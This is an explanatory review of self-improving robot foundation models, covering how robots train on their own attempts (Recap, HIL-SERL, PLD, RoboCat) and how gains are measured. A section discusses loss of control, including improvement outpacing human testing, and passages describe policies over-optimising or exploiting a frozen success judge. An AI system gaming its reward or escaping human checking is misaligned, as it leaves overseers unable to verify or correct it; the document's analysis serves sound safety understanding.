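# Self-improving robot foundation models and loss of control: how gains are measured, what limits them, and what unsupervised training requires

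## What is a self-improving robot, and what would losing control of one mean?

A self-improving robot is one whose control software is trained on records of the robot's own attempts at a task. Most of the research so far is on manipulation, in which robot arms grasp, fold, insert and stack objects. These robots are less independent than the name suggests. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that robots carry out more and more tasks alone, while people still do most of the work of improving them. People collect and review the data, diagnose unfamiliar failures, design the training and make the final choice of which new version to adopt. The question of control arises as people stop doing those jobs.

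### An arm that keeps missing its grasp

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces the field with the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Suppose the object is a mug, and the gripper always closes slightly to one side of the handle.

A robot's policy is the learned controller that turns what the robot observes (camera images, joint angles, perhaps force readings) into its next movement. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. A robot foundation model is a large pretrained policy meant for many tasks, and sometimes for many robot bodies. One that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and outputs actions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its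 core is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and another 860 million parameters generate joint angles and gripper commands at a rate of 50 per second.

The simplest way to train a policy is imitation learning. A person steers the arm by remote control through good grasps, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the demonstrated action in each recorded situation. If the gripper drifts slightly off the mug, into a position that no demonstration covers, the policy may not output a good action, and small errors compound. One remedy is human intervention, in which someone watches the arm and takes over when it makes a mistake. The corrections become training data for the positions where the arm goes wrong.

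In reinforcement learning, the arm tries various movements and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, for example 1 for a stable grasp and 0 for anything else. Training then makes the movements that led to reward more likely. A real robot doesn't get this number automatically, so it needs a success judge, which may be a person, a sensor check or a learned model that evaluates the camera images. It is also hard to tell from a single score at the end of a long attempt which movements mattered, so many methods train a second network, the value function, to predict from any moment how well the attempt will turn out.

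A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task by a policy. A reset is the step that returns the scene to a usable starting state. If a robot arm knocks a mug off the table, a person usually does the reset by picking it up.

The same miss can have different causes, as Luo and colleagues point out, and each needs a different repair. The policy may never produce the small backward movement that would rescue the grasp, in which case an expert can demonstrate it. If the robot relies on a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action, that model may wrongly represent a light touch as a firm hold, and fresh contact data can correct it. The robot may also have recovered from this miss last week without storing the recovery. If training keeps applying the wrong kind of repair, the fault lies in the learning procedure, the rules for what experience to collect, how to judge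 it and how to train on it. A system that revised those rules and also got better at producing its own later improvements would show recursive self-improvement, which is a far stronger claim than getting better at handling mugs.

### One round of the loop

Amin and colleagues' method, Recap, is a good example of the loop on real hardware. It starts with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The team then trains this model further on demonstrations of a single task, such as making espresso, and puts it on the robot.

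To collect data, the robot attempts the task repeatedly. It works alone on some attempts, while on others an expert operator watches and takes over to prevent a bad failure or to show how to recover from a mistake.

*Judging.* Each rollout receives a label, success or failure, which determines its rewards. Every time step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. A value function trained on these rewards in effect predicts how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 40 steps as the gripper approaches the mug, and 20 after the robot has moved for 10 steps. That movement shortened the predicted remainder by 20 steps while using only 10, so it was 10 steps better than expected. If it had instead nudged the mug away and raised the prediction to 60, it would have been 30 steps worse than expected.

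*Training.* The VLA trains on all the data so far, good and bad, with a short text tag that marks each action as better or worse than a set threshold. Human corrections always get the favourable tag, on the assumption that experts make good corrections. When the robot goes back to work, the VLA receives the favourable tag as part of its input, so it outputs the kind of action that had that tag in training.

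*Redeploying.* The new version replaces the old one and collects the next batch. One pass through all four steps is a round. Amin and colleagues restart training from the original pretrained model in every round instead of continuing from the latest version, because they found this helped avoid drift. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The team also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight.

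People are involved at every stage of the loop. They choose the task, define success (for the T-shirt, folded and stacked within 200 seconds), give demonstrations, supply feedback on outcomes and step in with corrections. Whether a loop with so much human help counts as self-improvement depends partly on the definition, and the two reviews of October 2026 define it differently. Luo and colleagues allow human demonstration, correction, reset and approval, as long as experience leaves a lasting change that affects later attempts or later learning. Zhou and colleagues also require that no person directly edits the robot's models, the code around them or the improvement procedure. The looser definition fits the robots that exist, while the stricter one is closer to what running without supervision would involve.

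### Where the idea comes from

Robots have learned from their own grasps at scale for more than ten years. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed Baxter robot make about 50,000 grasp attempts over 700 hours. A force sensor in the gripper detected whether each attempt succeeded, and people only switched the robot on and placed objects on the table. Random attempts succeeded 8% of the time. A network trained on those attempts then chose the grasps, which raised the success rate during collection to 38%, and the new attempts were added to the training data. The gains levelled off quickly. The network's accuracy at predicting which grasps would work rose from 76.9% to 79.3% after one round of this retraining and was 79.5% after three.

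Three years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning to about 580,000 grasps by seven robot arms. A crude hand-written routine that succeeded in 15–30% of attempts collected the first grasps, and the learned policy took over once it reached 50%. Trained only on the stored grasps, the policy picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. Further training, during which the arms collected another 28,000 grasps, raised this to 96%. People replaced the objects every four hours during business hours and left the arms unattended at night and on weekends. Grasping is unusually well suited to unattended collection because the arm can test for success by dropping whatever it holds and comparing camera images, and an object dropped back into the bin is ready for the next attempt.

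With generalist models, researchers began using a robot's own data to train the next model. In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) started with a policy trained on many tasks and several kinds of arm, and adapted it to a new task with 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations. The adapted policy then collected many more rollouts, which they added to the training set of the next generalist. They reset the scene by running one task to undo another, for example removing a part that the arm had just inserted. Human annotators marked the moment of success in sample episodes, and the researchers trained a model on these labels to detect success. The experiments covered one successful iteration of the cycle.

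### Why a robot is different from software that improves itself

Self-improvement is easier for software agents than for robots. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retraining an agent's underlying model from changing the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it, and describes the second route as typically faster and easier to reverse. Many self-improving software agents can test a candidate change automatically and, if it fails, can often go back to a saved copy.

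Every trial with the arm and the mug takes time and wears the machine. Pinto and Gupta's roughly 50,000 attempts averaged about 50 seconds each, and only about 6,300 succeeded. Someone or something must also reset the scene. Conditions change during practice because grippers wear, calibration drifts, and objects end up in new places. A change in the success rate over a week may therefore come from the policy or from worn gripper pads.

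A robot is also limited by what it can observe. A force sensor can register that the fingers hold something, but not that the handle has cracked. A plain failure label does not distinguish a badly aimed grasp from a slip, although the two need different fixes. Luo and colleagues point out that an error by the success judge can reinforce a faulty action, which the robot then carries out on hardware. For example, if the judge counts a mug wedged against the table edge as a stable grasp, the next version will wedge mugs more often.

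Finally, restoring a robot's earlier software does not repair a mug it has broken. Zhou and colleagues count harm to people who share the workspace among the irreversible outcomes. They conclude that trial and error, which digital self-improvement depends on, takes few resources in software but is resource-intensive and risky for robots.

### What losing control would mean

Definitions of loss of control vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes these from the everyday case of a system behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Loss of control would require a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives it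 access and opportunity. The definition concentrates on active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, rather than passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their own control weakens.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, finds such scenarios weakly plausible and argues that this justifies continuing to monitor the capabilities that could contribute to them. Both cover general-purpose AI, so their judgments do not transfer directly to a robot arm that retrains itself on grasps.

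Under the strict definition of loss of control, it is an accident when a robot arm smashes a mug. It is also an accident when an arm trains itself into smashing mugs, as long as someone can still switch it off and restore an earlier version. For robots, it is more useful to define loss of control more widely, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, correct or stop the system. This wider definition covers two quite different situations.

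One kind of loss of control is a dangerous movement that nobody can stop in time. At 50 commands per second, a robot executes about a dozen commands before a person with a quarter-second reaction time even starts to reach for the stop button. This kind of loss is brief because cutting the power ends it, but that doesn't undo any harm the arm has already done. A policy that never changes can produce such a movement too. Self-training adds the possibility that the policy may have changed since somebody last tested it.

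The other is an improvement process that changes the robot faster than people can check it. Suppose a round of training takes one day, a proper test of each new version takes three, and new versions go into service as soon as training ends. By the time the test of version 1 is complete, version 4 is running. Each movement may look harmless, and a stop button still works, but nobody can vouch for the current version. This can happen without the robot deceiving or resisting anyone, so it is closer to passive loss of control than to active.

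Three days is a reasonable time to allow for a test. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time takes about 430 trials of each, by the standard calculation (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). If every trial ran to the 200-second limit for folding a T-shirt, testing each version would take 24 hours of robot time, not counting resets. The trials would measure only success at the task, not rare dangerous movements.

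The slowness of physical trials limits how fast a robot can improve as long as it has to practise on hardware, because collecting new experience takes robot time, just as testing does. Practice in simulation weakens that limit because simulated trials are fast and easy to repeat. But they leave out some physical effects, so the tests that settle whether a new version is safe still have to run on a physical robot. A loop that practises mainly in simulation could therefore produce new versions faster than they can be tested for safety.

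## How does a robot turn its own attempts into training data?

The record of a rollout consists of camera images, joint positions and the commands the policy issued. To learn from it, a policy needs either an action to copy in each recorded situation or a score that makes the recorded action more or less likely next time. A successful rollout comes close to supplying actions to copy, because its actions led to success. Failed rollouts are harder to use because, as *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, the record contains what the robot did but not which other action would have worked. Researchers fill that gap in several ways, each better suited to some failures than others.

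### Copying successes and relabelling failures

Filtered imitation is the simplest method. A success judge labels each rollout a success or a failure, and researchers discard the failures and train the policy to copy the actions in the successes, as they earlier trained it to copy human demonstrations. This amounts to a crude form of reinforcement learning in which every action has a weight of 1 if its rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed.

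The method makes the robot more consistent. If an arm grasps a mug in six attempts out of ten, training on those six makes successful grasps more frequent. But the method can't add a movement that never occurred in a successful attempt, and it favours whatever the robot already does well. Suppose the arm succeeds half the time when the mug's handle points left and 5% of the time when it points right. After 100 attempts of each kind, only 5 of the 55 successes, or 9% of the new training data, come from the harder case. Training also copies any fumbling on the way to a success, because the judge accepts or rejects the whole attempt.

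Hindsight relabelling makes some use of failed attempts by replacing the original goal in the record with the one the attempt reached. Suppose a robot was told to push a blue cube to a green star but pushed it to a red pentagon. The attempt is still a good example of "push the blue cube to the red pentagon", so the robot can be trained to imitate it under that instruction. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) reports that RoboCat's developers relabelled its attempts this way, but adds that imitating relabelled data can fail to improve a policy.

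Relabelling helps when the robot moves competently but reaches the wrong goal, in a task where most end states are goals somebody might ask for, such as pushing blocks around a table. A rollout that ends with a mug on the floor has little training value under any label, and even the relabelled cube rollout contains no example of how to reach the green star.

### A reward from the steps remaining

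Plain imitation weights all copied actions equally. Rewards can be used to score them, but for most manipulation tasks nobody has a formula for computing a sensible reward from camera images. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues derive a reward from ordinary human demonstrations.

"Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models" starts with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and trains it on demonstrations with two objectives. Given an image and a goal, the model has to predict the action the person took next and the number of steps left until the person reached the goal. The second objective needs no extra labelling, because the recording shows when the person reached the goal.

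Let d(o, g) be the average number of remaining steps that the model predicts for observation o and goal g. The reward for an action at step t is the fall in that prediction:

rₜ = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

An attempt counts as successful, and ends, when the prediction drops to a very small number of steps s:

success if d(o, g) ≤ s

Ending the attempt matters because otherwise much of the data would show a robot sitting idle next to a finished task. Each action then gets a return, which adds up the rewards from that point on and discounts later ones by a factor γ, here 0.9:

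Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Finally, training adjusts the policy p to reduce this loss, with c = 0.05 to keep the updates small:

loss = −c · Rₜ · log p(aₜ | oₜ, g)

This is REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods. A positive return makes the recorded action more likely in that situation, and a negative return makes it less likely.

Suppose the predictions over three actions are 30, 28, 31 and 27. The rewards are +2, −3 and +4, and if the attempt ends there, the returns are 2.54, 0.6 and 4. The second action pushed the block away from the goal, yet its return is slightly positive because a good recovery immediately followed. Such misleading returns should average out over many attempts, but they are one reason policy gradients need a lot of data.

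The reward also keeps the robot near behaviour that people have demonstrated. If each step costs one point, then −d is the value function V of the demonstrators, and the reward equals V(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ). That difference splits into two parts:

rₜ = (1 − γ)V(oₜ₊₁) + [γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)]

The part in brackets is a standard kind of reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The other part is larger in situations where the demonstrators would soon have finished. Training therefore pushes the policy to finish faster than the demonstrators did and to avoid situations they handled badly. The drawback is that a shortcut through unfamiliar situations may score poorly even if it works.

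During practice, one copy of the trained model stays frozen and supplies the rewards and the success signal, while training updates a second copy, which acts as the policy. The policy can't alter the frozen copy, but it can still drift towards actions that the frozen copy scores too highly.

Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues tested the method mainly on LanguageTable, a set-up in which an arm pushes coloured blocks around a table on written instructions. They ran three real-world experiments with three or four robot stations, each lasting about 20 hours, spread over five days. A policy trained on a fifth of the available demonstrations succeeded 63% of the time. According to the project page for *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), practice that added 15% more episodes raised the success rate to 87.5%, while four times as many demonstrations, with no practice, left it at 62%.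 The paper describes the same practice as about 3% more episodes because it counts against the full set of demonstrations. Both percentages include only episodes in which the instruction was to move one block to another, so unrelated demonstrations don't distort the comparison. Practice probably helped more because it produces the situations that this particular policy gets into, while extra demonstrations mostly repeat the situations that people get into.

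One operator looked after all the stations, whereas collecting demonstrations by remote control takes one person per robot. The operator gave no success labels, but reset a station when a block fell off the table or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for about five minutes. The operator could also stop an attempt that had gone badly wrong.

The method depends on camera images that show whether the task succeeded. In a simulated task in which two arms insert a peg into a socket, the images didn't show whether the peg was all the way in, so the researchers added a small bonus from the simulator for full insertion. With that bonus, 5,000 demonstrations plus 2,500 practice episodes worked better than 10,000 demonstrations. The method also depends on broad pretraining, since reward models that started from random weights gave erratic results and barely helped when demonstrations were scarce.

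To test for new skills, the team replaced the blocks with a single artificial banana, which had not appeared in the demonstrations, and had the policy push it to named parts of the table. A banana spins when pushed in the wrong place, so the old technique often failed. After about eight hours of training on two stations, success rose from roughly 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or tips, where it spins less. Nobody had demonstrated this technique. But because the task used the same arm and flat pushing movements, and the policy already succeeded in most attempts at the start, the result is better evidence of adaptation to a new object than of learning a skill from nothing.

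Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues observed that performance can fall if training continues after success rates peak, and they suspect that the policy over-optimises the reward. The predicted steps may keep falling after real performance has stopped improving, so deciding when to stop requires a measure from outside the training loop. People also chose the tasks. The team tried letting a separate model propose instructions from the camera image and saw success rates rise, but left the results out of their main findings because operators had set up some of the stations incorrectly.

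### Grading actions against the usual

Recap, the method of Amin and colleagues, also scores an action by the fall in predicted remaining steps, but subtracts the steps that the action took. The score is called the advantage:

Aₜ = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(oₜ₊N) − V(oₜ)

During practice on a task, N is 50, or about one second of movement. Each round retrains the value function V on all the data so far, so the standard of comparison comes to include the robot's own recent attempts. In the LanguageTable experiments, by contrast, the judge stayed frozen.

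The team sets the threshold for the favourable tag so that about 40% of the new data in each round exceed it. For T-shirts and shorts, they lowered this share to 10%. The policy already folded those reliably but slowly, and the stricter threshold singled out the quickest and most effective actions. Filtered imitation has trouble correcting slowness because slow and quick folds both count as successes.

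Amin and colleagues compared Recap, which still trains on poor actions, with advantage-weighted regression, which gives low-scoring actions little or no weight. They describe advantage-weighted regression as effectively a kind of filtered imitation. On the same data, it reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower policies than Recap.

The amount of practice, and of human help, varied by task:

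| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Successful completions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | none | up 50% |
| Eleven kinds of laundry | 450 | 287 | more than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | doubled |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | more than doubled |

Just over half of the espresso attempts involved an expert at the controls. People also rated the attempts on several quality measures and reset the scenes. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that a robot can improve from its own attempts alone, at least when its policy already works and only needs to get faster.

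A separate experiment targeted a single fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy met the stricter standard 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning alone, without corrections or further demonstrations, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes among the data for the same experiment. While this discrepancy remains, the 97% is weak evidence that practice alone can remove a specific fault.

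Recap helps little when the right action never turns up. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds new solutions only through randomness in the policy and human corrections. Exaggerating the effect of the favourable tag when the robot runs pushes the policy harder towards high-scoring actions, but they found that strong settings can make the movements overly aggressive, so they used moderate ones.

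### Learning from takeovers

When the policy doesn't produce the right movement by chance, a person can supply it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a method that builds the whole training process around such corrections. HIL-SERL trains a small network for a single task, not a robot foundation model, but it shows unusually clearly what corrections contribute.

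An operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples, typically 200 successes and 1,000 failures. These train a classifier that gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The operator then collects 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot starts practising while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse if the arm gets stuck or heads for a position it can't get out of.

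The system stores experience in two replay buffers, which are collections of past steps that training can reuse. One starts with the demonstrations, and the other holds data from practice. When a person takes over from the policy, their actions go into both buffers, while the policy's own actions go only into the practice buffer. Every training batch draws half its examples from each buffer, so a few dozen good demonstrations continue to influence training even after hours of clumsy practice have filled the other buffer.

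Training doesn't simply copy the corrections. A second network, Q, estimates how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. Each update moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

Q(s, a) → r + γQ(s′, a′)

A success at the end raises the estimated value of the step before it, then of the step before that, back to the start. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. When a person frees a jammed memory card, the record gives the network an example of how to clear the jam, but the policy can later find a quicker way. Training favors quicker ways because discounting gives an early success a higher value than a late one.

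Luo, Xu and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train policies for twelve tasks, from inserting memory cards to fitting a timing belt with two arms. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for eleven of the tasks and six hours for the belt. Every policy succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7%. For ten of the tasks, they had the same number of practice episodes and comparable human intervention, so the difference on those tasks comes largely from how training used the data. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

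When the robot trained with 200 demonstrations but no corrective takeovers, its success rate fell to 48% for inserting a memory card and to zero for fitting a car dashboard panel. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. In precise assembly, a robot can get stuck in many ways and has few ways to recover, so it rarely finds the right one through trial and error.

The operator's skill also matters. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the person produced that success and Q then overestimates how good the earlier situations were for the policy. Takeovers became shorter and less frequent as the policies improved, and eventually stopped, but somebody had to watch until then. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, and training for each task still begins with 20 human demonstrations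 and continues with human corrections.

Replay addresses a different problem from takeovers: it protects against forgetting and against wasting rare and expensive experience. But old records also contain the mistakes of earlier policies, and imitating everything in the buffer would bring those mistakes back. Replay therefore works best with a method that can score actions, as HIL-SERL and Recap do. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding each batch after training on it, which made training more stable but required collecting more data on the robots.

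### Constructing the missing correction

Chen and colleagues try to do without the operator. Their method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, uses a recorded failure to infer what the robot might have done differently. It uses three models, all pretrained on videos of people handling objects: a policy, a value model that estimates progress towards the goal, and a dynamics model, which is a world model for short series of actions.

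Take a moment in a failed attempt to put a mug on a shelf. The method searches the robot's successful attempts for moments with a similar progress score, and picks the one that looks most like the failed scene. If nothing is similar enough, it produces no correction. Otherwise it generates a set of candidate actions by mixing two outputs of the policy. The policy builds an action by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it, and at each adjustment the method combines the direction v for the failed scene with the direction v′ for the successful one:

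v + w(v′ − v)

Each candidate gets a random weight w between 0.1 and 1. The higher w is, the closer the candidate is to the successful attempt and the further it is from what the policy would have done. The dynamics model predicts the outcome of each candidate, and the value model scores the predictions. The best-scoring action then replaces the original one in the training data.

Chen and colleagues tested this on seven real tasks with two robots, a mobile Stretch 3 and a fixed Franka arm. People gave a small set of demonstrations for each task but made no corrections during the improvement stage. Policies that only imitated the demonstrations succeeded 40% of the time on average, and the improved policies succeeded 81% of the time. On the five Stretch tasks, the team also compared the method's corrections with imagined rollouts from the same models and the same robot data. The success rate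 was 85.3% with the corrections and 70.7% with the imagined rollouts. This comparison is better evidence for the method than the rise from 40% to 81%, because the improved policies in the first comparison also had extra robot experience.

The method suits near misses, where the robot was in a recoverable position and has succeeded from a similar one before. If the robot has never succeeded, the method has no reference to work from. Always choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value is also risky, because it favours candidates whose value the models overestimate. The team ran some of the chosen corrections on the robots and found that they enabled recovery, but says the similarity checks don't guarantee it.

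Two other approaches generate both failures and corrections. *FailSafe* (2025) automatically generates failed movements, maps each faulty arm position to its counterpart in a correct movement, and keeps the recovery action only after verifying that it works. Verifying a recovery is stronger evidence than predicting that it will work, but a given robot may not fail in the ways that *FailSafe* generates. *CARE* (2026) addresses this by collecting failures from 100 rollouts, in simulation and on real hardware, and modelling how the robot goes wrong at each stage of a task. It then generates new failures of the same kinds, along with demonstrations of how to recover from them. This helps with common errors that the robot has already made, but less with failures that didn't appear in those 100 rollouts.

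### Many robots, one policy

All these methods can pool experience from several robots. In Recap's T-shirt experiment, four robots collected the 300 attempts in each round before training began. The LanguageTable system alternated between collection and training much more often. Its stations sent their data to a shared buffer, and a central controller paused all the stations as soon as the buffer held enough for 16 training updates. They then resumed with the new policy.

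With a batch size of 64, those 16 updates need only 1,024 recorded steps. Three robots running at the system's top rate of five commands per second produce that many in a little over a minute of movement. Each new version of the policy differs only slightly from the last, but a fleet could run hundreds of versions in 20 hours, far more than anyone could test. Pooling data also spreads the success judge's errors, because every station contributes examples of the same mistake and then runs the policy trained on them.

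## How can one tell whether a robot's own data have become better?

As a robot practises, its recordings contain fewer failures, but this alone doesn't make them better training data. Suppose an arm has learned to grasp a mug perfectly from directly above. Every recording now shows the same clean grasp, so a policy trained on them gets no examples of what to do when the gripper arrives slightly to one side. Last month's clumsier recordings, which include near misses and recoveries, might have improved the policy more. The training value of a dataset is how much it improves a policy trained on it, and the only direct way to measure this is to train a policy on the data and test it.

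### Three claims and the comparison each one needs

Luo and colleagues separate several claims that the word "self-improvement" tends to run together, and define each by the experiment that would establish it.

The simplest claim is that the robot acts better. Let L be the learner before a round of practice, usually a policy, and L′ the learner afterwards. J(L) is the score that L gets, such as its success rate, in a protected evaluation, which is a test of outcomes that the system being improved can neither change nor train on. The robot acts better if

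J(L′) > J(L)

Most of the gains reported for practising robots come from comparing scores before and after practice. This comparison doesn't show why the score rose. The cause may be the robot's new recordings, a person's corrections, or more training on old data.

To show that the data are useful, somebody has to train another learner on them. Let L₀ be an agreed starting point, such as a pretrained VLA, and let P be the learning procedure. P(L₀) is the learner that P produces from L₀ within a fixed budget. Let A be something kept from earlier practice, such as a set of recordings, and let P(L₀; A) be the learner that the same procedure produces when it also has access to A. The data help a later learner if

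J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀))

The formula compares having the data with not having them. To test whether a robot's data have improved, one would train one copy of L₀ on this month's recordings, A, and another on last month's, B, then compare J(P(L₀; A)) with J(P(L₀; B)).

A further claim is that a revised learning procedure teaches better. Luo and colleagues write the procedure as P = (c, e, d, u), where c chooses what experience to collect, e evaluates the outcomes, d selects the training data and u turns them into an update. If P′ is the revised procedure, the comparison is between P′(L₀) and P(L₀), which they shorten to

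J(P′) > J(P)

For the mug, P might collect grasps from random positions, while P′ collects more grasps from positions where earlier ones failed. If both start from the same policy and get ten hours of robot time, and P′ produces the better policy, then P′ is the better training procedure. The inequality would hold even if a person had thought of the revision, so it doesn't by itself show that a robot improved the way it learns.

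All of these comparisons depend on matched learners, which have the same starting point, training budget and test, and differ only in the component under study. If the learner with the new data also trained for twice as long, started from a stronger model, or was tested when the gripper had new pads, any improvement could come from that difference instead of the data.

Matching budgets is difficult because a budget can be counted in several ways. Two datasets of 200 recordings each may differ in length, so one contains more actions to copy. They may also have taken different amounts of robot time to collect. Matching the number of recordings tests something slightly different from matching hours on the robot, and matching hours is closer to what a robot fleet's owner would want to know.

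The training value of data also depends on the policy being trained. A recording of an arm freeing a jammed mug helps a policy that tends to jam mugs, but does little for one that never jams them. The same dataset can therefore lose value as the policy improves.

### Two perfect collectors whose data differed

*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test on real hardware of the training value of a robot's own data. Its method, PLD (Probe, Learn, Distill), improves a VLA, here π0, in three stages.

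First, the researchers freeze the VLA and train a small specialist network for each task. The specialist doesn't control the arm alone. It sees the action a_b that the VLA proposes and adds a correction a_δ:

ā = a_b + a_δ

A limit on the size of the correction keeps the arm's movements close to what the VLA would have done, so early practice isn't random flailing. The specialist learns by reinforcement learning, with a Q network and two replay buffers, much as in HIL-SERL. But the first buffer contains the VLA's own successful attempts instead of human demonstrations, and no human takes over the robot during practice.

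In the second stage, the robot collects data. The VLA starts each attempt and runs for a random number of steps, which the researchers call probing. Then the specialist takes over and completes the task. If the VLA tends to nudge a cube to an awkward place, it will do so during some of these openings, and the recording will show how to get from there to a successful grasp. In the last stage, the VLA trains on the successful recordings by plain imitation.

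Xiao and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm with two tasks, picking up a cube and inserting a peg. They first fine-tuned π0 on 200 human demonstrations. They then trained two collectors, one with PLD and one with RLPD, an existing reinforcement learning method without a VLA to guide it. Both collectors reached 100% success on both tasks within two hours, without human takeovers, so they were equally good by the usual measure.

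Each collector then supplied 200 successful recordings, and the researchers fine-tuned π0 on each set. They trained a third version further on human data. The paper describes only one batch of human demonstrations, the original 200, so this version was probably trained on the same recordings again. The researchers tested each policy in 30 trials per task, from randomised starting positions.

| Data for the final training | Peg insertion | Cube pick-up |
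|---|---|---|
| PLD collector | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| RLPD collector | 30 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Human demonstrations | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The difference in cube pick-up came largely from one corner of the workspace. Policies trained on the RLPD or human data often pushed the cube into the upper left corner, where the gripper got stuck. The policy trained on PLD data moved the cube out of the corner and then grasped it. Of the three datasets, only the PLD recordings included that corner.

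This explains how data from two collectors with perfect success rates can differ so much in their value for training. The RLPD collector never went to the corner, so its data contained no examples of recovering from it. The policy trained on that data was less precise and did go there, where it had nothing to copy. Good training data for this policy has to cover the places where the policy itself goes wrong, and a collector's success rate doesn't show whether its data does. On the peg task, all three policies had perfect scores, so the task was too easy to show any difference between the datasets.

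The advantage of PLD data over human data persisted in harder scenes. With clutter on the table, the policy trained on PLD data picked up the blue cube 28 times out of 30, compared with 12 for the policy trained on human data. For a red cube, which the training data didn't include, the counts were 20 and 10.

It is less certain which part of PLD produced the improvement. The two collectors differed in more than probing, since only one had the VLA's guidance throughout. In simulation, the researchers varied probing alone. They drew the number of probing steps at the start of each attempt at random between zero and a fraction α of the maximum attempt length, and tried five values of α from 0 to 0.8. The fine-tuned policy improved as α rose to 0.6 and got worse beyond that. So probing helps up to a point, but it also makes the recordings longer. Part of the benefit may come from having more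 recorded steps in the same number of recordings, although that would hardly account for the corner.

A robot that trains only on its own successes may learn less than it would from the same amount of other data. Xiao and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. They fine-tuned π0 on equal amounts of data from PLD, human demonstrations, and successful attempts by the unimproved VLA (filtered imitation). When the data covered a tenth of the tasks, the success rates on those tasks were 94% for PLD, 80% for human data and 52% for the VLA's own successes. On the tasks left out of training, they were 24%, 21% and 6%. When the data covered all 90 tasks, they were 87%, 82% and 49%.

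Human data were still better for some purposes. On ten longer tasks, with one human demonstration of each, the policy trained on PLD data did better than the one trained on the VLA's own successes but worse than the one trained on human demonstrations. On tasks left out of training, PLD and human data worked about equally well once the data covered at least 60% of the tasks. The hardware result therefore doesn't show that robots' data are generally better than people's, since someone who had watched the policy get stuck could also have demonstrated the way out of the corner.

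PLD nearly fits the formula for a better learning procedure, because its rule for collecting experience differs from the comparison method's and the final learners are matched. But the researchers invented that rule. The robot collected better data by following it but did not revise it.

### How much did RoboCat learn from its own data?

The published results for RoboCat, an early generalist robot model trained partly on its predecessors' recordings, include a controlled comparison and a much more famous one that is confounded.

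In a well-known comparison from their RoboCat announcement, Bousmalis and colleagues reported that the first version succeeded 36% of the time on previously unseen tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and the final version 74%. The final version had trained on the robots' own recordings, but they attributed the improvement to RoboCat's growing breadth of experience, which includes much more than those recordings.

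Robots collected their own data for eleven tasks. The paper's entries add up to about 112,000 such attempts, a third of them successful, compared with about 32,000 attempts supplied by people for the same tasks. But the final version also trained on simulated gear tasks, for which people had recorded some 707,000 episodes by remote control, over six times as many as the robots collected themselves. The whole training set had about 4.1 million episodes, most of them from specialist policies trained in simulation. Self-collected attempts made up under 3% of the total but about 43% of the episodes from real robots, so they could have mattered a good deal for real tasks. The jump from 36% to 74% can't be used to measure their effect, because new tasks, new human demonstrations and self-collected data were all added together.

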